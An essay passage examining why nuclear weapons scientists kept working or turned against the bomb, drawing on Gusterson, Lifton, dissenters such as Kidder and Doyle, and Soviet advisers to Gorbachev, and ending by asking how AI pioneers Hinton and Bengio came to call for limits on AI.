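In a later talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson said that more of the weapons scientists were liberal than conservative, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or been active in the civil rights movement. About 70 percent were active Christians, mostly in mainstream churches. He also met Jews, Mormons, atheists and three Buddhists. A few evangelical designers troubled him because they thought their bombs were part of God's plan to end the world in fire.

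He also said in the talk that hostility to communism did not drive them. But his first contact, who had escaped from North Korea as a young man, said he had wanted to work on nuclear weapons to help fight communism.

Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at Livermore since 1957, gave a different account of its leaders in *At Peace With the Bomb* (1989). He wrote that many, and possibly most, of the top managers were fairly hawkish, and that people who did not share their outlook were not promoted to high positions. Both accounts could be right, since liberals could design bombs at Livermore while hawks ran the laboratory and spoke for it in Washington.

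Politics and religion therefore explain little about who stayed. Robert Aldridge's Catholic faith helped lead him to quit designing missiles, but many Christians in Livermore's churches saw no conflict between their religion and their work.

### How a recruit becomes a weapons scientist

Few designers told Gusterson that they had set out to build bombs. They talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the best computers and lasers. Many wanted to avoid the grant applications and tenure battles of a university career, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. One professor told Gusterson that his kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories and his cut-throat ones became professors.

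A former Vietnam protester finished his studies when physics jobs were scarce. He chose to work on nuclear rather than conventional weapons because he thought conventional weapons would actually kill people. Another designer, whom Gusterson calls Sylvia, had an aunt who suffered radiation sickness after Hiroshima. According to a summary by McMaster University, Sylvia said she took the job partly because she feared big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. She knew more than most designers about what a bomb does to people, but she stayed in the work and opposed a halt to testing.

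New employees first had to get a "Q" clearance, which gives access to nuclear secrets. They learned from the security checks that they belonged to a select group, and also learned to watch their own behaviour, for example by staying away from peace meetings. They could not discuss their work at home. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that one wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview for a book. Secrecy also made it harder to leave, because scientists might not be able to show other employers what they had done.

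When Gusterson asked scientists about the ethics of the job, they repeatedly told him he was lucky to have found someone who thought about it, because their colleagues did not. They were evidently wrong about each other, which may explain why some critics thought that nobody cared. The Los Alamos Study Group, an organisation critical of the laboratories, reproduces two such judgements from *Nuclear Rites*. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, believed most employees had never thought much about the morality of the work. Debra Rosenthal said people at two laboratories in New Mexico never talked about ethics. People can think about a question without talking about it, but someone who believes he is the only one with doubts is less likely to raise them.

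Designers joked about their work. When Gusterson presented his research, a hydrogen bomb designer came in a loincloth and shook a rattle inside a goat's head whenever Gusterson made a point. Gusterson thought the designer was mocking the idea that scientists were a primitive tribe. After American nuclear testing stopped in 1992, another scientist put a sign on his office door offering to work for food.

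Until then, a nuclear test was the high point of a designer's training. Beginners worked under experienced designers until they got a test of their own, and only a few of the ideas they proposed were scheduled for testing. An elite designer spent about 18 months preparing. In the last weeks the team might work 70 or 80 hours a week, and some people slept on cots in their offices. Workers in Nevada then lowered the bomb, which everyone called a "device", into a deep hole with instruments that had a tiny fraction of a second to measure the explosion before it destroyed them. The designers watched needles flicker in a control room. Within hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater, and some designers later went back to look at theirs. Gusterson said in an interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that by the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million and the United States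 carried out about 18 a year.

Nuclear test results established the designer's reputation as well as the bomb's. Gusterson argues that the results also convinced scientists they were in control, because they had predicted what the bomb would do and watched it happen. He thinks this confidence carried over to deterrence, so that scientists came to see a successful test as a sign that the whole system worked as planned. But a test is evidence only that a bomb explodes when its designers want it to, not that a frightened government will decide against using one.

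Gusterson changed too. He had arrived with nightmares about nuclear war, but he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and the nightmares stopped. He had never held a clearance, been paid by the laboratory or tested a bomb, so friendship and familiarity were apparently enough to make nuclear weapons feel less frightening.

### Weapons that exist so as never to be used

When Gusterson asked designers whether anyone would ever use their weapons, they answered, "No, of course not." Several thought their work was more ethical than making napalm or land mines, which militaries buy in order to use. One was proud of having saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war.

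Paul Brown, then working at Livermore, argued in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989) that a weapon that deters an attack serves its purpose without anyone firing it. He also argued that a scientist who refuses to work on weapons must consider what would happen without them. Brown thought the world would be less stable and a major war more likely.

Brown thought nuclear weapons could be used. He quoted the political scientist Joseph Nye, who pointed out that weapons deter nobody if there is no prospect of their being used. The designers who told Gusterson "of course not" were therefore claiming too much. A more careful version of their argument is that nuclear weapons carry a small risk of a terrible war but prevent wars that would otherwise be likely. Someone can think hard about the victims and still accept this empirical claim.

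Brown's main evidence was 43 years without a major war between the superpowers. But a 1 percent chance of nuclear war every year would still have left a 65 percent chance of getting through those 43 years without one, so the peaceful record does not rule out such a risk. Over a century, the same annual risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not. Brown did not expect deterrence to last for ever, which partly answers this objection. He thought the lasting solutions would be political and social, and that weapons technology would "buy time" until people achieved them.

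Even someone who accepts deterrence can doubt that it requires new weapons. Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary, thought a few hundred weapons, at most 500, would be enough. Brown preferred what he called dynamic deterrence, in which designers keep modernising the weapons because the other side keeps changing its own forces. If McNamara was right, much of the work at Livermore was unnecessary even though deterrence worked.

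Brown also argued that insiders could make policy more sensible. While Livermore was developing the warhead for the new MX missile, its analysts told a presidential commission that every proposed way of basing the missile was flawed. The Reagan administration was accusing the Soviets of breaking a limit on underground tests, but other Livermore scientists concluded that they were broadly keeping to it. A designer who saw colleagues contradict the government could reasonably think he would do more good by staying.

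The protests at the gates, including one in 1982 at which police arrested more than 1,200 people, did not change Brown's mind. He wrote that the protesters made him and his colleagues examine the ethics of their work more thoroughly, and that this strengthened their convictions. He also helped sustain private discussions between weapons scientists and the region's churches, which began after several Catholic scientists approached the bishop of Oakland. Almost 100 people came to the seventh meeting, held at the laboratory in December 1988. Some Livermore scientists did discuss ethics with each other, but the attendance, which included many outsiders, was small compared with the laboratory's workforce of more than 8,000.

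Some designers kept this conviction for decades. Ramos, Gusterson's opponent in the debate, believed passionately that his work was honourable and later became in effect the historian of Livermore's weapons programme, according to his oral history at the American Institute of Physics. Edward Teller was still promoting new weapons in his late seventies.

### Numbing and the trouble with denial

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, gave a much less favourable explanation. He thought that people who lived with nuclear weapons had become numb to what the weapons do, which he called "psychic numbing" in *Illusions of the Second Nuclear Age* (Lifton, 2001). Fear makes a person step out of the way of a speeding car, but he argued that nuclear weapons are too vast and remote a threat to trigger the same reaction. He called the near-worship of the weapons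 as a source of safety and power "nuclearism".

The 2001 essay is about the public and political leaders. The earlier book by Lifton and Markusen, *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), drew on interviews with physicists and retired admirals and compared the arms race with the Nazi genocide. They proposed that weapons professionals also engage in "doubling", keeping a murderous self apart from a humane one. Kirkus Reviews admired the psychological insights but was not fully persuaded by the Nazi comparison. An abstract of the book in an Energy Department database suggests that politics probably motivated the scientists more than psychology did, citing fear of a German bomb and then of a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

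Some of what Gusterson found fits the idea of numbing. Scientists described bomb victims as "carbonized" rather than burned, and most of those he interviewed mentioned the human effects of their weapons only in passing. He compared three men who had watched above-ground explosions. The first found the sight spectacular and enjoyed his work. The second felt a heavy foreboding and had lasting misgivings. The third was so terrified that he wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons.

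These three cases suggest that bodily fear can affect weapons scientists in ways that technical knowledge does not. If so, the 1963 treaty that Andrei Sakharov wanted unintentionally removed a source of that fear, because it moved the tests underground, and later designers saw only instrument needles and a crater. But Gusterson chose the three men to illustrate his argument, and the first was not frightened.

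Numbing is hard to test as an explanation of why people stay, because it fits every possible response. A designer's nightmares can be read as a sign that he knows the truth about his work, sound sleep as numbness, and a careful argument for deterrence as rationalisation. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that he is wrong. Nye had complained that some critics of deterrence invent theories about their opponents' motives instead of answering their arguments, and Brown said this was what troubled him most about the demonstrators.

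People can also explain away peace activists' reasons as psychology. Gusterson suggested that activists were embracing the vulnerability that weapons scientists have to repress. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who had interviewed activists himself, objected that fear of their own deaths did not drive them, and that they felt responsible for the world they would leave behind. Both activists and weapons designers were entitled to have people judge their reasons on the merits.

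Lifton could still be right about how weapons scientists live with their work. But numbing doesn't show that the work is a mistake, since surgeons also have to stop reacting to blood. To show that numbing keeps people in weapons work, a researcher would need evidence that similar designers behave differently when something restores their feelings. Gusterson's third witness suggests this, but is only one case.

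Gusterson found that most people at the weapons laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not know that the nuclear powers had promised to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and eliminate their nuclear weapons. The promise is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States ratified in 1970. One designer flatly told Gusterson he was wrong about the promise, so Gusterson went home, copied the treaty and mailed it to the designer.

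### Why some people speak only after leaving

Lifton applied his idea of retirement syndrome to officials who criticised their own policies only on leaving office. The examples in Common Dreams (2007) include McNamara; President Eisenhower, who warned of the military-industrial complex as he left office; and General George Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces until 1994 and two years later called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. None of these men designed weapons. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the Navy's nuclear fleet, comes closer. According to FlaglerLive, he gave Congress a warning like Eisenhower's in January 1982, four days before he retired.

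The label describes when people speak but does not explain why they wait. Four explanations are plausible, and each leads us to expect different evidence:

| Possible reason for a late change | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to speak | Private letters or diaries that record the same doubts years earlier |
| Loss of a stake in the work | More conversions among people who also gave up consulting and clearances than among those who kept them |
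| Age | Similar changes among people of the same age who are still employed |
| New information | Changes that follow a particular event, among current and former staff alike |

Butler's case doesn't help distinguish most of these explanations, because by the time he spoke out he was older, free to speak and no longer had a stake, and the Soviet Union had disappeared. Theodore Taylor's case is more useful. He turned against the bomb about nine years after he left Los Alamos, which suggests that he changed his mind because of what he learned at the Pentagon rather than because he had left the laboratory.

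DeWitt's case shows that a weapons scientist can become a public critic while still on the staff. In the mid-1970s he came to believe that the weapons establishment wanted to keep the arms race going indefinitely, and he began to say so in public. Speaking out may have been easier for him because he had never designed a weapon.

Lists of retired critics also leave out everyone who retired and said nothing. A fair test would follow all the designers who left a laboratory in a given period and compare them with colleagues of the same age who stayed. Without that comparison, readers can easily mistake a few famous conversions for a general effect of retirement.

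### What happened to people who dissented

Ray Kidder, a veteran designer at Livermore, challenged the laboratory's main argument for testing. Managers insisted that they had to explode some old bombs to be sure the others would work. Kidder thought that experienced designers could judge the weapons' condition and that factories could replace ageing ones with new copies. In 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let him study the question. The director agreed and gave Kidder the information he needed. Brown, a co-author of the laboratory's rival report, cited this as proof that the laboratory tolerated dissent.

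Kidder's side lost the argument in the late 1980s, but in May 1993 the energy secretary invited him and two other physicists to debate the laboratories' directors in front of her. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, one director finally offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got as much money as before. The government agreed and paid for lasers and supercomputers. Within about ten years, Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to insisting that they were not. Better computers explain some of this change, but it also suggests that funding had influenced what the laboratory's managers thought was technically necessary.

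Other dissenters suffered more for speaking out. DeWitt kept his job, but he wrote that public criticism had done little to help his career. In 1983, Roy Woodruff, who later gave up his Livermore post over the X-ray laser, told a reporter that the evidence did not prove Soviet cheating on tests. By his account, the energy secretary telephoned him at 5:30 in the morning to ask how he dared oppose the administration, and apologised when Woodruff replied that he worked for the University of California.

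Andreas Toupadakis resigned from a classified job in Livermore's programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. In an open letter, he asked whether countries keep such weapons out of fear or mainly so that the strong can exploit the weak. He later said that scientists grow dependent on comfortable jobs and deceive themselves to justify staying, which is close to Lifton's view. *Scientist's Resignation Raises Questions About Nuclear Policy*, a press release from the Institute for Public Accuracy, a campaign group, reports that he was teaching part-time for a small fraction of his old salary, without health insurance. Taylor, who praised him in the release, said that Toupadakis had been hired to deal with environmental problems from dismantling weapons. So he was probably not a designer, and he may have felt misled about the job as well as opposed to the weapons.

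James Doyle, a political scientist, lost his job at Los Alamos after working there for 17 years on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In February 2013 he published an article in the journal *Survival* that called deterrence a myth and argued for abolition, which was President Obama's stated goal. He had written it in his own time, and the laboratory's reviewers had cleared it before publication.

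Within a week the laboratory decided the article contained secrets. Three trained reviewers found nothing classified in it, but the chief classification officer overruled them, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014). Officials ordered Doyle to bring in his home computer so they could erase his drafts, and warned he would lose a day's pay for each day he refused. They suspended his main clearance for a month and stopped his work-related travel. The laboratory dismissed him on July 8, 2014, the day after the Center asked the government about the dispute.

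Doyle believed this was retaliation, but the laboratory told him he was part of a round of layoffs. His former supervisor said that money for his kind of work had been hard to find for some years. An internal review found that both Doyle and the people who thought his article was classified had acted in good faith. The State Department's classification office agreed that the article contained secrets, while several former officials saw nothing sensitive in it. The timing is suspicious but does not prove why he was dismissed.

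Doyle had never worked on the bombs, so he was not a convert, but his colleagues could see what happened to him. One employee told the Center that Doyle's views had upset management but not the scientists who worked with him. If that is right, a scientist at Los Alamos who privately agreed with him had a new reason to keep quiet.

### How many had doubts

Secrecy and fear of losing their jobs make it hard to know how many of the scientists who stayed privately disagreed with their laboratories. Gusterson could report only the range of opinion among people who agreed to talk, and DeWitt gave only an insider's impression. DeWitt thought that most participants eventually recognised that nuclear weapons had little if any military use, and that most staff considered deterrence a sufficient justification for their careers. Both can be true, because a weapon with little use in battle can still deter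 an attack.

At a 1983 reunion in Los Alamos, veterans of the Manhattan Project signed a statement in favour of disarmament. The signatures are easy to count, but the count leaves out veterans who had died or did not attend, and it is weak evidence about people who chose weapons work after Hiroshima.

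## Which conditions separate those who turned from those who stayed?

No single condition separates the scientists who turned from those who stayed. Each plausible condition was absent in at least one scientist who turned and present in at least one who stayed. Many of those who turned had learned something that undercut their particular reason for doing the work. This is the closest thing to a shared condition, but the evidence for it depends heavily on how they later remembered their reasons.

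The table compares eleven converts. Many of the dates in the third column rest on a man's own account.

| Convert | Weapons work | When he turned | What he had newly learned | Had his original reason lapsed? | Position then | Where he could go | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | 1939–44 | Left in 1944, campaigned from the 1950s | Germany was not working on a bomb | Yes | Physicist with the British mission | A post at Liverpool | Abolition, with a small UN deterrent |
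| Bethe | Second World War; 1950–53 | No single date; worked for limits from 1957 | Decoys could beat missile defences | For the fission bomb, yes; for the hydrogen bomb, no | Professor and presidential adviser | Already at a university | A test ban, no missile defence |
| Sakharov | 1948–68 | 1957–58 | How many people fallout would harm | Partly: he thought the balance of power no longer needed most tests | Leading designer at Arzamas-16 | Pure physics in Moscow | An end to tests above ground, then restraint on missile defence |
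| Taylor | 1949–56; Pentagon from 1964 | 1965–66, by most of his accounts | The size and poor management of the arsenal | The Soviet rivalry had not, but his hope that bombs would end war had | Deputy director of a Pentagon agency | A short contract in Vienna | Control of nuclear material, later abolition |
| Kistiakowsky | Second World War; missile advice in the 1950s | Between 1960 and the late 1960s | The overkill in the war plan | For the missiles, no | Adviser to the president, then the Pentagon | Harvard | A less wasteful plan, later a mass movement |
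| York | Second World War; 1949–61 | Gradually, from 1957 | Better weapons would not make the country safer | No | Livermore director, then head of Pentagon research | University of California | A test ban, no missile defence or multiple warheads |
| Garwin | From about 1950, for some four decades | By the 1960s | Nothing sudden | No | IBM physicist and government adviser | Already outside | A test ban, no missile defence |
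| Aldridge | 1957–73 | Early 1970s | Missiles were becoming accurate enough for a first strike | In his view, yes | Group leader at Lockheed | Nothing comparable | No first-strike missiles |
| Parnas | Consulting from the early 1970s | 1985–87 | Nobody could trust the software for missile defence | No | Professor and consultant | Already at a university | An end to SDI, then to the arms race |
| Alibek | Until about 1992 | 1991–92, public in 1998 | The Americans had no matching programme | Yes | Deputy head of Biopreparat | Kazakhstan, then the United States | Inspections of Russian sites |
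| Mirzayanov | More than 25 years | 1991 | Russia was still developing new chemical weapons | Largely: Moscow had agreed to disarm | Chemist at a secret institute | Nowhere; he lost his job | Disclosure, then a chemical weapons treaty |

### Why a list of converts cannot show a cause

A pattern in the table isn't enough to show what turned people against the bomb. For example, Taylor, Kistiakowsky and York had all advised or worked for the Pentagon, but that may not be why they turned.

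An invented example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a country has 1,000 bomb designers, 10 of whom convert, and 8 of those 10 once served in the Pentagon. A historian who interviews the 10 will probably conclude that the Pentagon opened their eyes. But the conclusion depends on how many of the other 990 served there too:

| Designers who served in the Pentagon | Conversion rate among them | Conversion rate among the rest |
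|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 of 50, or 16% | 2 of 950, or about 0.2% |
| 800 | 8 of 800, or 1% | 2 of 200, or 1% |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 weapons designers became arms-control advocates, and 8 of those 10 had served. If only 50 of the 1,000 designers had served, those who did were about 76 times as likely to convert as those who didn't. If 800 had served, both groups were equally likely to convert. A historian who studied only the ten converts couldn't tell which was true, because their life stories would be the same in both cases.

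No such counts seem to exist for Los Alamos, Livermore or Arzamas-16. Even if they did, the service might not be the cause of a difference in rates, because scientists and their employers both influence who takes which job. Taylor took a large pay cut to go to the Pentagon, and one obituary dated his first doubts to before 1956, so he may have gone because he was already restless.

The list also favours eminent people. Historians can find the memoranda of a president's science adviser in the archives, but they will find almost nothing from a technician who quit and wrote to his local newspaper. So the table may include many senior men because historians are more likely to notice their conversions.

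Individual cases can still rule out strong claims. If one scientist turned without a given condition, it is not necessary for turning, and if another stayed despite having it, it is not sufficient. The condition may still matter, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who never smoked get the disease and many smokers do not.

### What they learned

Rotblat and Alibek are the best evidence that scientists turn when they can no longer justify their work by pointing to a rival's program. Each found that the rival he feared was not racing. But Taylor and York turned while the Soviet arsenal was growing, and almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working after Germany surrendered.

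News about a rival's programme was unlikely to change the minds of some scientists who stayed. Robert Gilpin sorted the American atomic scientists into schools of thought in a 1962 book, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Some hoped for international control, and others accepted a limited arsenal to contain the Soviet Union. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence believed that control could work only in a completely open world, and that the arms race would therefore continue until the two sides settled their political differences. A scientist who agreed with Teller had no reason to stop just because the Soviets were behind.

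Seeing a weapon's effects or the plans for its use seems to have mattered to Sakharov and Kistiakowsky. Parnas saw neither and turned while studying what the software had to do. John Foster held the same jobs in which York had seen the arsenal grow, yet he defended multiple warheads. Taylor is an even better test, because he studied Soviet targets in 1950 without turning but was appalled by what he saw at the Pentagon in 1965. He may have learned more in 1965, but he already knew in 1950 what the bombs were for.

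Sakharov gave great weight to discovering that he had no say over how his government used his weapons. But the other scientists at the 1961 dinner heard Khrushchev's rebuke too, and they went back to work, as Sakharov did. York began to turn while presidents and defense secretaries were asking for his advice. Powerlessness may upset only people who thought they had influence. Four senior physicists wrote in 1945 that scientists had no special competence in decisions about the use of such weapons, and anyone who believed that had less reason to feel betrayed.

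Several converts, including Taylor, Kistiakowsky and Mirzayanov, describe distrusting officials. This is hard to interpret, because people who turn against a policy are likely to remember its defenders as liars. Kistiakowsky's 1960 memorandum on the war plan is better evidence than most, since he criticised the planners' methods years before he broke with the Pentagon. But distrust did not always lead to conversion. Roy Woodruff accused his director of suppressing the truth about the X-ray laser and then moved to another weapons laboratory. The official who congratulated Taylor for telling senators about the missiles' weakness had also known about it but kept quiet.

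### What let them act

York and Kistiakowsky changed their minds after moving from building weapons to advising on them, which gave them time and a wider view. But Foster made much the same move as York and did not change his mind. Sakharov began to object to bomb tests while he was still designing bombs, and Aldridge began to change his mind in the middle of a missile project. Retirement syndrome doesn't fit most of these men well either, because they began to change their minds while still in their jobs.

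A secure living outside weapons work made it easier to speak out. Bethe, Garwin and Parnas could offend the Pentagon without risking their livelihoods. Yet Teller stayed, though his reputation was as secure as Bethe's, while Aldridge left with ten children to support and Mirzayanov went to prison for speaking out. The most useful evidence comes from the colleagues who told Aldridge that they agreed with him but needed the security. It shows that financial need can keep a scientist who already has doubts from acting on them, though it doesn't explain where the doubts come from.

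Family could lead a weapons designer to question his work, but having children to support also gave him a reason to stay. Aldridge traced his doubts to a talk with his daughter. Taylor's mother kept asking him what his work was for, though he went on designing bombs for years after she first asked. Parnas's published reasons for resigning were about software, not family.

Contact with critics also had mixed results. Paul Brown of Livermore talked with churches and thought about the protesters at the gates, and became more convinced that he was right. Teller kept supporting weapons work despite his friendship with Leo Szilard, who campaigned for arms control. Contact with scientists on the other side may have mattered more. Alibek learned about the American programme by visiting one of its former sites, and talks with Americans probably changed some Soviet minds about missile defence.

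Livelihood and a change of job therefore help explain whether a doubter speaks up. The best explanation for the doubts themselves may be that a new fact contradicted the person's reason for doing the work. Rotblat wanted to deter Hitler, who turned out to have no bomb. Alibek wanted to match an American programme that did not exist. Aldridge thought his missiles were for retaliation until their accuracy made him think otherwise. The same facts might not have troubled someone who stayed and had a different reason for the work. Brown, for example, thought designers had to keep modernising because the Soviets kept changing their forces, so a new generation of missiles did not surprise him.

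This explanation has two weaknesses. People can find a new reason when the old one fails, as Bethe did once the hydrogen bomb looked possible. Converts may also have remembered whichever original reasons fit what they did later. Researchers could test the explanation better by asking designers, when they are hired, to write down what would make them stop, and then checking who stopped when it happened.

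### Leaving or arguing from within

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who object to what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to try voice first. Sakharov fits this well. He trusted Khrushchev and thought he might do some good in a crisis, so he objected privately for a decade before he took his case to the public.

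Leaving can make weapons scientists less effective critics. Someone who gives up a clearance loses access to current secrets but is still forbidden to reveal the old ones. Rotblat could not even tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

Bethe and Garwin largely avoided this problem because they had jobs elsewhere. They could criticise the government and still advise it, at least while officials wanted to hear from them. Aldridge, a group leader at Lockheed, had no such position. He objected to the missile's purpose, which he had little hope of changing, so he left and then campaigned.

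Staying had a price too, because an adviser tends to ask for what officials might grant, as Kistiakowsky did with the war plan.

Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that limited chances to leave can push people to organise and speak up, whereas some of Hirschman's later readers have concluded that people have power only if they can leave easily. The Chicago scientists of 1945 fit Schoppa's argument fairly well, since they wrote a report and a petition rather than resigning. But leaving was no easier at Los Alamos, and hardly anyone there organised before Hiroshima, which fits the argument badly.

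A threat to leave works only if the employer cannot easily replace the person. Scientists at Los Alamos had that leverage early in 1945, but nobody used it. Sakharov had much less when he threatened to resign in 1962, because a rival laboratory was building nearly identical bombs.

### The organisations that received them

Four kinds of organisation gave converts who wanted to argue in public or across borders the forum they needed, but there is little evidence that these organisations converted many weapons designers.

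Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to try to prevent an arms race, so they had reached their views before there was a federation to join. Members' views could also change after they joined. By the federation's own account, several active members were losing faith in international control by the late 1940s and coming to think that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union.

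In 1979 the federation elected Frank von Hippel as its chairman. He was a grandson of James Franck and a physicist who had never designed a weapon. According to *Citizen Scientist*, by von Hippel and Kurokawa, he moved from physics to public policy because of the Vietnam War and because he learned that officials had made big decisions about technology for political reasons. Vietnam and distrust of officials were also among Kistiakowsky's reasons, so both can turn scientists into critics whether or not they have worked on weapons.

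Pugwash began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of that name. They came as individuals rather than as government representatives. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, but the organisers broke with him within a few years because many Americans saw him as pro-Soviet. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes Pugwash's aims as influencing governments, giving scientists a way to communicate, and educating the public. Rotblat ran Pugwash for its first sixteen years.

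*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the main scholarly case for its influence, crediting it with a part in preparing the 1972 treaty on missile defence. A review in *Physics Today* called his argument powerful and noted that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss such scientists as amateurs.

Evangelista's evidence includes a change of mind by the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation. He seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case against missile defence in January 1964, but was more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. His government took longer to change its view. The Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev recalled, in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defence was moral and offence immoral. Sagdeev thought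 the government needed three or four years to accept the idea of limits.

It is unclear how much of this change came from Pugwash. Some Soviet scientists could read the American arguments for themselves, and Sakharov made a similar case to his country's leaders in 1967. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant documents are still secret, and that the influence of informal talks on government decisions is hard to trace. They also mention critics who saw Western arms-control scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Evangelista later wrote in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum that newer research gives a much richer account of the Soviet side than he could.

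In the West, scientists had less political power than popular movements, according to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*. The missile defence debate of the late 1960s supports this. Bethe and Garwin published their technical case in 1968, but it was suburban protesters who got Congress's attention.

Advising presidents is the most likely of the four to have changed designers' minds, because it gave them information that their laboratories did not. York and Kistiakowsky both described learning a great deal in government. But Eisenhower wanted arms-control talks, so he may have picked advisers who were open to them. Official advice also overlapped with unofficial diplomacy. Garwin told Peace Magazine that he used to talk with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, before travelling to Moscow with a private study group.

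### The scientists who advised Gorbachev

The Committee of Soviet Scientists had the most direct access to a leader. It formed within the Soviet Academy of Sciences after President Reagan's missile defence speech of March 1983. A few months later it wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, asking whether American physicists had changed their minds about missile defence. They had not, and that November a group from the federation went to Moscow. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) names the committee's leaders as three physicists, Evgeny Velikhov, Sagdeev and Sergei Kapitsa, and a military historian, Andrei Kokoshin.

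Velikhov comes closest of the four to being a convert. He had developed powerful lasers that interested the Soviet military, and in 1983 he led a critical review of Soviet plans to use lasers against missiles. Sagdeev told Peace Magazine that Velikhov's dealings with the military-industrial complex helped persuade them that something had to be done. Sagdeev also remembered older colleagues at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute who had spent years on the bomb and were already wondering how to save the world from nuclear war. Some weapons scientists may therefore have passed their doubts on to younger physicists without campaigning themselves.

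In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study which concluded that the Soviet Union should not copy Reagan's missile defence programme, because countermeasures would be cheaper and more effective. Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain that December and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. By September Gorbachev was calling missile defence "sheer fantasy". He phased out most of the Soviet Union's own programmes over the next two years.

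Velikhov also helped answer the American objection that nobody could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985, but Reagan refused to join him. In May 1986 Velikhov signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to put seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American seismologists arrived in July. By Velikhov's account, when members of the Politburo objected, he told Gorbachev that the Americans were already there.

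The House of Representatives responded quickly, voting in August 1986 to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same. Supporters of a moratorium needed six more years to find enough votes in the Senate.

Nearly all of this comes from people who took part. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, claim only that they and many others helped. Von Hippel also knew that Soviet reformers were using him to show foreign support for their proposals. His organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, had about 5,000 members, but its name may have made this easier by making it sound as if it spoke for the whole profession.

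Gorbachev had his own reasons to end the arms race, so the committee probably influenced how he did it more than whether he tried. He also got advice from others. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making nuclear cuts conditional on American restraint over missile defence, and Sakharov, just released from exile, was arguing the same in public. That December Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated 2,611 missiles.

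Scientists with access to Gorbachev could also pass on mistaken claims. The director of another Soviet institute told Velikhov that he could detect nuclear warheads on ships from miles away, and Velikhov told Gorbachev before anyone had checked the claim. According to Sagdeev, several scientists, including the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory, signed a letter saying that the method could not work, but officials kept the letter from Gorbachev. When Soviet and American scientists tested detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea in July 1989, the institute director's system failed. A different Soviet detector, mounted on a helicopter, detected a warhead from 70 metres.

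Velikhov's influence had limits at home as well. In 1989 Gorbachev asked Velikhov to chair the new parliament's committee on the armed forces, and he agreed. Sagdeev soon learned that the military-industrial complex had insisted on its own candidate.

Scientists could also promote disarmament without changing anyone's mind about the weapons. In October 1991, at a workshop in Washington, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff approached Viktor Mikhailov, a weapons physicist and the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov could support this without turning against nuclear weapons. The plan that followed used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion.

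## Which AI developers have turned, and what do they say changed their minds?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the clearest converts among the people who built modern AI. Both spent decades on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, and began calling for limits on AI in 2023. Most other developers who have asked for limits either worried about the danger before they took the job or are still building the systems they want to slow down.

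### Hinton and Bengio

In November 2015, while Hinton was working part-time at Google, The New Yorker printed a conversation between him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hinton expected it "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

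In May 2023 Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. A reporter had recorded his earlier views eight years before he announced the change, whereas Theodore Taylor's early views on the bomb are known mainly from Taylor's own later accounts.

Hinton gave MIT Technology Review two reasons that month. The first was that OpenAI's GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person, even though the largest language models had only up to about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does. The second was that digital systems can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a model each study something different, they can combine what they learn by exchanging the numbers that store it, while a teacher has to pass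 on knowledge in sentences. For forty years Hinton had assumed that researchers would improve neural networks by making them more like brains, but he now suspected that the networks were already better in some ways.

One objection to the comparison of size is that a model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may just have had more to learn from. Hinton replied that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, as people do. That weakens the objection, but being able to recall many facts doesn't mean a model can outwit people.

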